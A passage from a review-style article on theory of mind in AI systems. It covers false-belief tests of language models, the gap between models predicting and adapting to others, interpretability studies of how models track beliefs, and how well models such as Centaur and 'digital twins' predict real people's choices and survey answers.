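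Adding more types of partner would make the games harder, but not necessarily more like an office. The researchers built each game so that one or two hidden facts mattered and came up in every episode. With real people, many facts matter a little, and some, such as how a person behaves in an emergency, matter so rarely that an assistant gets almost no reward in training for learning them.

The experiments also leave open whether a built-in model of others is better than letting a general network learn one. A fair test would give both agents the same memory, training partners and amount of computation. Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't include an agent with an explicit model. In the foraging experiment, only the agent with an opponent model had a record of past observations, and MetaMind differs from its competitors in several ways at once. The results so far suggest that a built-in model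 is most useful when it supplies something a learner would otherwise struggle to get, such as a memory of what it has seen or a training signal that arrives before the reward.

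## Language models: tests of theory of mind and what is found inside

Unlike the networks in the last section, a large language model may have learned much about minds from its training text before it interacts with anyone. Researchers have mostly tested this with stories that psychologists devised for testing children.

### The false-belief test

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a test in which a child hears about someone who puts an object in one place and leaves. While he is away, somebody moves it, and the child has to say where he will look for it. Children who name the object's real location haven't separated what he believes from what they know.

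Another version uses a misleading label. A woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. The right answer to "What does she believe is in the bag?" is chocolate. If the bag is transparent but the story is otherwise the same, the right answer is popcorn, because she can see it.

Early in 2023, Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares to the level of a nine-year-old. Tomer Ullman responded by altering the tasks slightly, for example by making a bag transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes many cases where GPT-3.5 passed the original task but missed that the change had removed the false belief. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. Someone who understands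 why a woman is wrong about what is in an opaque bag would not expect her to be wrong when the bag is transparent.

Kosinski's final study, published in 2024, was stricter. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks. To pass one, a model also had to correctly answer questions about matching stories in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved about as many tasks as six-year-olds do. That year, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wider set of tests. The model did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony and other non-literal language.

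### Altered stories and newer models

Many of Ullman's alterations no longer cause much trouble. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on his, in case newer models had read the originals in training. They gave them to reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and to a version of Claude with its reasoning switched on or off. The models date from about 2025. In four of the fourteen questions, which follow alterations where the returning character can see the object, nearly every model failed:

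| Model | Score on ten questions | Score on the four "in plain view" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

In one of the four, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In Ullman's version of this story, the object lies on top of its container, so anyone who walks back into the room will see it. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues argue that the difference is obvious only to a reader who pictures the room. The intended answer is also debatable, since Adu might well head for the chest before he notices the suitcase. The scores show that such failures still happened, but there were too few questions to tell how common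 they are.

A new game avoids familiar stories altogether. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, published in July, had two copies of a model choose from the same four words without communicating. They succeeded if they chose the same word. The researchers gave each copy a profession, and the list contained a word related to each profession, a word loosely related to both, and a common word related to neither. A cook and a gardener, for example, might see "knife", "spade", "herb" and "time". What they should choose depends on who knows what:

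- If each knows the other's profession, "herb" is the natural meeting point.
- If the cook knows that the other is a gardener, but the gardener knows nothing about the cook, the gardener has no reason to choose anything except "spade". The cook should realise this and choose "spade" too.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and choose "time".

Both players always know which of these situations they are in. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly all games of the first two kinds. When neither player knew the other's profession, even this model had trouble unless it was told to think about what the other player knew. The other thirteen models, nearly all much smaller, typically succeeded in 20% to 30% of games when only one player was informed. Most often, the informed player failed to allow for the other's ignorance.

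The expected answers can be disputed here too. A clever cook who sees "spade" on the list might guess that the other player is a gardener, and then "herb" makes sense even though nobody has told the cook anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and graded the models' reasoning, so its own high score deserves some caution. Each model played with a copy of itself, and the two copies may have agreed partly because they share the same habits, so working with a different model would be harder.

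### Predicting another agent and adapting to it

All of these tests measure, in some way, whether a model knows what someone believes, but an assistant also has to act on that knowledge. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests measure only the ability to predict another agent, which they call literal theory of mind. They contrast it with functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent, which they measure by regret. We usually assume that a person who can make the prediction will also use it, but we need to check this for a language model.

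They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A player who notices that the opponent always chooses rock should play paper from then on. Choosing at random has a regret of about 1 point a round. The researchers also asked the models to predict the opponent's next move, and calculated what the regret would have been if the models had played the best reply to their own predictions:

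| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reduced to 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learner with a table | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 predicted the opponent's moves almost perfectly but played hardly better than chance. The reduced version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played very well, but when asked for the opponent's next move, it was wrong more than a third of the time. A model can therefore be good at either predicting an opponent or adapting to it without being good at the other, as was also true of Shukla's learners.

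Giving Mixtral its own prediction of the opponent's move before it chose didn't help. Riemer and colleagues then told a later model, Llama-3 70B, what the opponent was about to do. Its regret was 0.24, still about three times that of the simple learner, which had to work everything out from experience. Its regret fell to 0.10 when they also told it to maximise its reward and removed the table of payoffs from the instructions. They suspect that these models have trouble reasoning over a long record of play, which would mean the failure has less to do with understanding the opponent than with using a long text. The reduced DeepSeek-R1 wasn't reliable either, and its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that responded to its moves much as tit for tat does.

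*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the problem the knowing-doing gap. A related gap appears even when models only answer questions. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), models tested on SimpleToM, a 2024 benchmark, were good at identifying what a character knew but much worse at predicting what the character would do as a result.

### Whether newer models adapt

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested GPT-5 in a harder version of the game from Riemer's experiment, with opponents that adapted. The three opponents reasoned zero, one and two steps about the other player, and each played 40 rounds. GPT-5 won more points than people did against all three. People and DeepSeek's chat model did worse as their opponents reasoned more steps, while GPT-5's results improved slightly.

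Llama-2's failure at rock-paper-scissors is therefore weak evidence about later models. It is less certain that GPT-5 reads opponents better than people do, because the people had three seconds for each move, while GPT-5 could write out its reasoning. Sohail and colleagues also inferred how many steps GPT-5 was thinking by fitting mathematical models to its choices, rather than observing its beliefs directly.

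They also tried an inspection game, in which the model plays an employee who works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how the employee would respond. On its own, DeepSeek shirked in more than 98% of rounds and averaged 18 points a round, compared with about 27 for people. The researchers then had it predict the employer's choice each round and used the prediction to select the best reply. Its average rose to 25, although its predictions were no better than guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more this way, even with predictions that were worse than guessing.

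These gains probably came from the models varying their choices when they had to make a prediction each round, since an employee who always shirks is easy to exploit. Accurate knowledge of the employer can't explain the gains. GPT-4.1 did predict better than chance, and with this method it earned about as much as people. The higher scores alone would suggest that all three models had learned to predict their employer.

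A different way to test action is to have a model produce a belief in someone else. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models goals such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. One solution is to bring both into the break room, send Liam out and then move Ava. For each goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which it had already come about, and asked the model what everyone believed. The table gives the results for goals that involved false beliefs:

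| Model | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of the models were much better at describing false beliefs than at bringing them about. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, and was the only model to outperform the people in the study, who moved the characters around on a screen. But its answers to questions about a goal were a poor predictor of whether it would achieve that goal. It succeeded 82% of the time when it had answered all the questions correctly, and 73% of the time when it had got some wrong.

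GPT-5's success also varied more than people's did when the same kind of goal came up in a different setting, such as a hotel instead of a hospital. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more than people do on associations between words. The characters in their test were also unusually easy to manage, since they went wherever the model sent them and did nothing on their own. The model had to keep track of what they had seen, but not work out what they wanted.

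The gap looked much wider in *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, in a simulated house in May. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has some private information and can send only a few messages. On the harder tasks, the models averaged 45% on questions about what the other agents knew, but succeeded in only about 5% of their attempts at the tasks. No model completed the same task in all three tries.

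The researchers accepted a task only after checking that agents could complete it when they all had the private information, so trouble moving around the house doesn't explain the failures. In one case, an agent knew which cabinet its partners needed but told them only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. An office assistant would make the same mistake if it knew that the lawyer hadn't seen the new meeting time and could have told him, but let him go to the wrong room.

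But the way Juneja and colleagues chose the hard tasks probably exaggerates the gap. A program wrote the tasks using earlier ones as examples, and leading models had failed to complete 90% of those examples. This selected for failures to act but not for failures to answer questions. On the standard tasks, for which 80% of the examples were failed tasks, the seven models averaged 19% for both answering and acting. The two Gemini models completed tasks more often (39% and 43%) than they answered the questions correctly (28% each). The hard tasks show that current models still fail to use what they know about their partners, but not how often this would happen in tasks that weren't selected for difficulty.

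### Adding explicit inference about beliefs and goals

A designer can also move some of the work from the language model to a program that reasons explicitly about beliefs and goals. AutoToM, which Zhining Zhang, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a language model with the planning in reverse that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum described. The language model proposes what a character might want or believe and estimates how likely the character's actions would be under each possibility. The program then combines these estimates using the rules of probability. If the result is too uncertain, the program adds another belief or goal, or an earlier part of the story, and tries again.

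Suppose the trainee opens a cupboard that holds both tea and coffee beans, and the question is which drink she wants. The language model estimates that she would open it with probability 0.9 if she wanted tea and 0.6 if she wanted coffee. If both drinks were equally likely to begin with, the probability that she wants tea is now 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. The program then adds her beliefs about the coffee pot. In the story, she has just walked past the pot and seen that it is full, so if she wanted coffee she would open the cupboard with probability only 0.1. This raises the probability that she wants tea to 0.9.

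Zhang, Jin and colleagues reported that AutoToM outperformed plain language models and reasoning models on a group of theory-of-mind benchmarks. Anyone can also inspect its steps, so if it misjudges the trainee, an engineer can find out whether it left out a motive or assigned the wrong probability. But the possibilities and probabilities still come from the language model. If the model leaves out the possibility that she is getting the beans for someone else, the answer will miss it even if the arithmetic is correct.

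De Haan and colleagues list several related methods. Thought Tracing keeps a set of hypotheses about a character's mind and adjusts their weights as the story goes on. Perspective-taking, a simpler method, has the model remove everything a character doesn't know before answering. The researchers also saw reasoning models do something like this without being told to. Claude, for example, listed what each character had said and seen before working out what one of them believed. Models may therefore now get part of the benefit of these added methods from their own reasoning.

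The gain from such reasoning depends on how well the model carries it out. In the word game, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told to consider what its partner knew. Most of the weaker models followed the same instruction but then contradicted the facts they had been given, for example by claiming that their partner knew something it had not been told. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning helps models find the right answer more reliably, but doubt that it gives them a new kind of theory of mind.

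People can also correct a model of themselves more easily if it is explicit. SAMI, which introduces students on an online course at Georgia Tech to each other, has served more than 11,000 users and stores facts about each student in a knowledge base. Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe an extension of it in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. If a student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as her home. When she objects, the extended system finds the step where it misread her, replaces the entry and explains what it changed. Nobody could correct a belief so directly if it were spread across a language model's activity, although researchers have begun to find such beliefs there.

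### Beliefs that researchers can read out of a transformer

Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a transformer that learns only to predict the next symbol forms belief states, like those about the accountant's mood. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, one of which has three hidden states. A belief about the current state then consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point, and the points that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal.

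The researchers took the network's internal activity after many sequences and looked for a linear map from this activity to the correct points in the triangle. The map reproduced the fractal. In another process, some beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol and differ only in what they imply about later ones. The network represented these beliefs differently too, although the information was spread over several layers, so it had stored more than it needed to predict the next symbol.

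This evidence is correlational, since Shai and colleagues did not change the beliefs inside the network to see whether its predictions changed too. The hidden process was also far simpler than a person and, like the accountant, did not respond to whoever was predicting it.

Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang did a similar study in 2024 with language models and stories about people. In one such story, a barista fills a jug with oat milk, then a colleague replaces it with almond milk, and the barista may or may not see the swap. The researchers trained linear probes to tell from a model's activity whether a statement such as "the jug contains oat milk" was true according to the barista, and whether it was true according to someone who knew everything. The probes could read out both from some of the model's attention heads (the parts that bring together information from different places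 in a text), so the model held information about what the barista believed as well as what was in the jug.

Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activity of these heads along the directions that the probes had found, and the model's accuracy on questions about beliefs changed considerably. This is evidence that the activity affects the answers, but it is rather coarse. Shifting the activity may also change other things, such as the model's preference for one type of answer, so the result doesn't show how the model gets from the story to the barista's belief.

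### How one model tracks who believes what

In 2025, Nikhil Prakash, Natalie Shapira and colleagues traced that process in more detail, using very short stories with two characters, two containers and two drinks. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing or what is in the other's container. The correct answers are that Bob believes the bottle contains beer and that he doesn't know what is in the cup.

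According to the researchers, Llama-3 70B gives each character, container and drink an internal label that records its order in the story. At the word "beer", the model stores the labels for the first character, the first container and the first drink together. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model uses their labels to find this place and retrieve the drink's label, which it then uses to look up the word "beer". The researchers call each of these two retrieval steps a lookback.

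The researchers tested this by copying activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose one story has beer first and coffee second, and the answer to its question is beer. Another has wine first and tea second, and the answer is tea. The researchers copy the activity that should contain the retrieved label from the second run into the first. If this activity contains the word "tea", the model should now answer "tea". If it contains only the label "second drink", the model should answer "coffee", the second drink in the first story. The answer changed as it should if the activity contains only the label.

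If the story mentions that Bob can see what Carla is doing, the model creates another label for the fact that one character can observe the other, and uses it to add what Carla knows to what it retrieves for Bob. When the researchers intervened on this step, the answers also changed as they expected. Their study gives causal evidence that the model represents who believes what, and of how it uses that information to answer.

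In the 2026 workshop volume, Ivan Chulo and Ananya Joshi combine causal and correlational evidence to argue that emotional processing mediates theory of mind in language models. They altered the activity of a small model, which improved its answers about beliefs, and used probes to find out what else had changed. The alteration caused the improvement, but the probes showed only that signals related to emotion rose at the same time. The claim that the alteration worked through those signals therefore still rests on correlation.

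### Pattern matching and the limits of the reply

A sceptic can say that all these tests reward pattern matching, since a model may have learned from many similar stories that people look for things where they left them. Claude's answer about the flower supports this objection, because Claude recognised the type of test but apparently missed what the alteration had changed. Testing models on new stories only partly answers the objection, because a newly worded story can still have a familiar structure.

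The interventions are a stronger reply because they do not depend on how impressive the answers are. If Llama-3 70B had only matched the story to a familiar type, replacing a label inside the model should not have changed the drink it named so predictably. At least for these stories, the model keeps a record of who has seen what and uses it to answer.

But a model can retrieve such a record correctly even when the record is wrong. If it assumes that a flower on a suitcase is as hidden as a flower inside one, it may look up a belief that Adu doesn't have. The experiment by Prakash and colleagues also used stories with a fixed form, and one can't assume that GPT-5 uses the same mechanism or that Llama-3 70B would use it in a long conversation. It would help to change a model's internal record of what a partner knows while they are working together, and see whether the model then sends the partner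 a different message. This could link the model's internal record to its actions, which matter more to an assistant's colleagues than its answers to questions.

Tracking a belief in a short story also requires only a simple model of a mind. In the story about the drinks, all that matters about Bob is what he thinks is in two containers, and the text either states this or makes it easy to infer. This is close to the minimal theory of mind that Butterfill and Apperly described. The engineer's reasons for refusing nine o'clock, by contrast, aren't in any text that the assistant has read. It has to infer them from a few replies, decide which matter for the meeting, and notice when they change. A model could pass every false-belief test and still fail to infer that he takes his daughter to school.

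## How well general models predict real people

Real people are a harder test than the characters in false-belief stories, whose beliefs the writer decides. Researchers have compared language models' predictions with the choices and answers of thousands of people. The model reads a text about one person, such as a record of past choices or an interview transcript, and predicts what that person will do next. The same network can predict different people by reading a different text for each, without storing a copy of anyone.

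### One model for 160 experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on human choices from Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. In many experiments, people chose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Others tested memory, learning or planning. The researchers turned each person's session into a text containing the instructions and everything the person saw, chose and won.

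They left 10% of the participants out of the training and had Centaur predict each of their choices from the instructions and the session so far. They compared it with ordinary Llama and with cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular experiments. The score was the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that a model gave to the choice the person really made. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or about 64%. The table converts the other scores in the same way:

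| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur predicted new people better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison. It also kept its lead over Llama when the task changed, but beating Llama doesn't always mean predicting well. The reasoning questions were modelled on a law school admission test, whose questions have five options. If these also had five, random guessing would have given each answer a probability of 20%.

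Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison also puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Researchers usually fit such a model to some of a person's choices and then use it to predict that person's other choices. Here the cognitive models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to, while Centaur could pick up a new person's habits from the session so far.

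### Whether Centaur follows the task

A model can score well in these tests by learning which sequences of choices are common, without understanding the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, a preprint by Xie and Zhu, raised this possibility. When they removed crucial information from the instructions, Centaur still did much better than the cognitive models.

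In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. In one version they removed the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the text contained. In both versions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. In a third version they removed everything except the person's choices, leaving only a string of letters, and Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices, and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

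The string of letters, their best evidence, shows that much of what makes people predictable in these tasks is habit, which a model can learn without knowing what the letters stand for. Learning someone's habits is a good way to predict them. For example, remembering the accountant's last two replies was nearly as useful as reasoning about his moods.

The instruction to choose J is weaker evidence. The people in the transcripts never saw it, so it did not affect their choices. A reader who sees someone ignore an instruction twenty times should expect them to ignore it again, and Centaur may have based its predictions on the same pattern. A fairer test would give real people new instructions and check whether Centaur predicts how their choices change.

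Centaur also predicted better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information Liu and Ding removed. Live Science asked Centaur's creators about the criticism but had received no response when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking*. The results on new tasks in their paper partly answer the criticism, because Centaur can't have memorised the answers to an experiment it never saw. But it could have learned habits that people show in many experiments, such as staying with a slot machine that has just paid out.

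### Predicting the next choice and simulating a session

In all these tests, Centaur was given the person's actual previous choices before it predicted the next one. Namazova and colleagues describe a 100-round game that shows how much this helps. One slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap after 50 rounds. A player might choose the first machine for 55 rounds, notice the change, and choose the second for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. If the model plays the game itself, it will choose the same machine in all 100 rounds, despite the swap.

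When Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur and Llama on this game, Centaur predicted the next choice better, but when playing alone it adapted less well to the swap. In some runs it never switched machines. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning program, so this part of the study doesn't test how well Centaur predicts people.

They also used a game in which people explore more when they have more rounds left. Centaur predicted real players about as well as a specialised model did, but when it played on its own, it didn't explore more in longer games. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on the same game and found that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams measured exploration differently, which may explain why they disagree. In a card-sorting test that was not part of Centaur's training, a specialised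 model predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them.

A scheduling assistant often needs to predict only the next reply, because it soon sees the real one and can correct itself. If it simulated the lawyer's replies about a year of meetings, small errors would build up, as they did when it rehearsed a hundred requests to the accountant.

### Matching a group without knowing its members

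Many uses of simulated people, such as market research, need only the average of a group. A model can get this average exactly right and still be nearly useless for predicting any one person. Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 employees would accept a meeting at nine o'clock and 40 would refuse. Three models predict what each of them will do:

| Model | Predicted acceptances | Correct predictions |
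|---|---|---|
| Predicts that everyone accepts | 100 | 60 |
| Picks 60 people at random | 60 | 52 on average |
| Picks 60 people, of whom 50 really accept | 60 | 80 |

The second model gets the group total exactly right but is barely better than a coin toss for individuals. On average, 36 of the 60 people it picks accept and 16 of the 40 it leaves out refuse, so it is right about 52 people in 100. The first model is far off on the group total, yet it predicts more individuals correctly. The third model uses real information about the employees, but it predicts the same total as the second, so the two can only be told apart by comparing predictions with answers person by person.

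Even predictions about groups need to be compared with a baseline. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts how groups of people answer survey questions, without interviews or records of individuals. On unseen questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Using the national figure for every group would have required changing only 5.6%.

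### Simulating a thousand people one by one

Joon Sung Park's team at Stanford University tested predictions about individuals in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their childhoods, work, families and views on society. The participants then filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. A language model read each person's interview and answered other questions as that person. The figures here come from a 2026 revision of the paper, in which the researchers repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5.

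The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of opinions and circumstances. The researchers removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview, and never gave the model the answer it had to predict. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again and gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

The paper's first version divided the model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency and arrived at about 85%. With the new figures, this method gives the third column of the table. The fourth column shows how far each method gets from always choosing the commonest answer to matching people's consistency:

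| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Divided by 79.5% | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Age, gender, race, politics and so on | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A method that ignores who is answering already scores 75%, so a score of 92% doesn't mean the model is a nearly perfect copy of the person. The fourth column gives a better idea of how much the model has learned about individuals, which is still a substantial amount. The model's answers also matched those of the person it was simulating 73% of the time, and those of a generic simulation of nobody in particular only 64% of the time. When the model knew only a person's demographic details, its answers matched the person's 61% of the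 time and the generic simulation's 75% of the time.

An accuracy of 73% per person is less impressive for an assistant arranging a meeting. If the assistant predicted five people's replies that accurately and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right only about 21% of the time.

Three of the paper's authors founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. The interviews are private, so outsiders can't repeat the simulations that depend on them.

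### How people's inconsistency limits prediction

No model can reliably predict an answer that the person would give differently on another day, but the 79.5% is not a strict upper limit. Suppose the engineer says yes with probability 0.9 each time someone asks him whether most people can be trusted, regardless of his earlier answers. Two of his answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. Dividing 90% by 82% gives a score of 110%. The prediction matches his first answer more often than his second answer does because the second answer varies at random and the prediction doesn't.

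Inconsistency in people's answers also limits how closely a model's predictions can correlate with them. For questions answered on a scale, participants' first and second answers had a correlation of 0.76. If the variation around their lasting opinions is random, predictions that matched those opinions exactly would have a correlation of √0.76, or about 0.87, with their first answers. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 for the simulations, or 0.74 after correcting for this inconsistency.

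The limit also depends on how far ahead the model has to predict. Two weeks is too short for most opinions to change, and some participants may have remembered their earlier answers. The researchers compared their results with an earlier study that followed people for several years. On 108 of the 131 shared questions, participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than the earlier study's reliability estimate. Even a model that predicts someone's answers perfectly today may therefore be less accurate about what they will say in two years.

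### Digital twins and new questions

Olivier Toubia and his colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans answer over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions. They then tested digital twins, in which a language model reads one person's answers and responds as that person. In a first test, the twins' average accuracy was about 72%, or 88% of the participants' own consistency. Results were much worse when researchers asked about subjects further from what the model already knew about a person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) argues that figures like those from the first test don't establish how many real people researchers could do without.

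Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Toubia, then invited the participants back for 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The studies covered 164 measures, such as whether people would share a news article or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. The team asked the twins the same questions and defined accuracy as 1 minus the difference between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

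| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the language model's own answer) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the model a person's answers to 500 questions made it almost no more accurate than giving it 14 facts such as the person's age, income and religion, but it did make the model a little better at ranking people. If the answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers means the model correctly picks which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time.

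A model can get better at ranking people without getting more accurate. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. If the model predicts 3 for both, it is off by one each time and can't tell them apart. If it predicts 3 and 5, it is still off by one each time but ranks them correctly. Its average for the pair also rises from 3, which was correct, to 4.

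The twins weren't especially good at predicting averages either, and surveying roughly ten people would have worked about as well. Their answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures, and they often correctly answered factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong. In a new experiment, they didn't show people's tendency to stick with the default option. But they showed it strongly in a famous experiment on the same effect, probably because the language model's training text included the published result.

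These results seem to contradict Park's because the two teams measured different things. Peng and colleagues calculated each correlation across people for one question. They report that Park's original study calculated each correlation across questions for one person. Nearly everybody agrees more with "I am a reliable worker" than with "I am often depressed", so a model that predicts this pattern for everyone will do well across questions but can't tell people apart. In Park's revised study, simulations that used only demographic details had a correlation of 0.73 with people's personality traits, yet their average error was the same as if they had predicted the sample average for everyone.

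The questions also differed. Park's model predicted survey answers from an interview on similar themes and, in the best version, from other answers to the same survey. Peng's twins used answers to personality tests and puzzles to predict responses to unfamiliar situations. Park's study shows a similar drop in accuracy in the economic games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. Simulations with the interview and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than the 0.27 for demographic details alone or the 0.28 for predicting the sample average. A specially trained model reached 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer. The participants' own decisions two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

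### What more information about a person adds

The first few facts about a person help the most. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 24 minutes provided about three quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographic details. Peng's digital twins did about as well with a summary of a person's answers as with the full text, which was ten times as long.

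Adding a different kind of information about a person can improve predictions more than adding another hour of the same kind. Interviews were most useful for predicting people's background and work, surveys were more useful for predicting their attitudes, and using both worked better than using either alone. In the interviews, participants directly answered about one survey question in ten, and for about four in ten they said something from which the model could infer the answer. For instance, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work.

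Peng and colleagues also tested whether a different method could predict better from the same 500 answers. They used XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program, and trained it on other participants' answers to the new questions, which the twins didn't have. Even when it was trained on 650 participants, the correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 participants. The twins therefore made fairly good use of the 500 answers, and much of the problem was probably that answers to general questions reveal little about how someone will respond to a particular news article. A larger training group might have raised XGBoost's correlation, so 0.29 isn't a firm limit.

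Better language models haven't solved the problem so far. The team tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best setup had a correlation of 0.23. Centaur was trained on ten million human choices but did worse than GPT-4.1 as the basis for the twins.

People who have known each other for a long time don't always predict each other well either, as the results for couples predicting each other's opinions show. An assistant that wants to know whether the sales manager will accept a meeting on Thursday will probably learn more by asking him one question about Thursday than 500 about his personality.

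### From answers to conduct

These studies all tested survey answers or choices in short experiments, and none followed what people did at work or at home over several months. The lawyer may sincerely tell an interviewer that he likes to help his colleagues and still refuse every meeting they propose. What people do over months also depends on events that no description of them contains, such as a client's bankruptcy or a child's illness.

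In 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on 160 teams that had tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was fifteen, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could use thousands of facts that researchers had collected since the child's birth, but their best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables. The project predates today's language models, but it suggests that more data or better algorithms will not necessarily make people's lives predictable.

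Predicting what people do is different from reproducing how they think. Binz and colleagues offer some evidence that Centaur resembles people internally. They could predict brain activity from its internal representations, and the predictions improved after Centaur was trained on human choices. This shows that Centaur and the brain contain some of the same information, but not that they process it in the same way. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether a match in behaviour is evidence of human-like thinking. Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator doesn't need to reproduce the process it predicts. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

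Park and colleagues suggest combining what people say about themselves with records of what they do, to better predict their behavior. They mention earlier work in which a model used a record of someone's everyday computer use, collected with consent, to predict what that person would do later. A scheduling assistant already has such a record in the company's calendars and e-mail.

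## Systems that play against or persuade people

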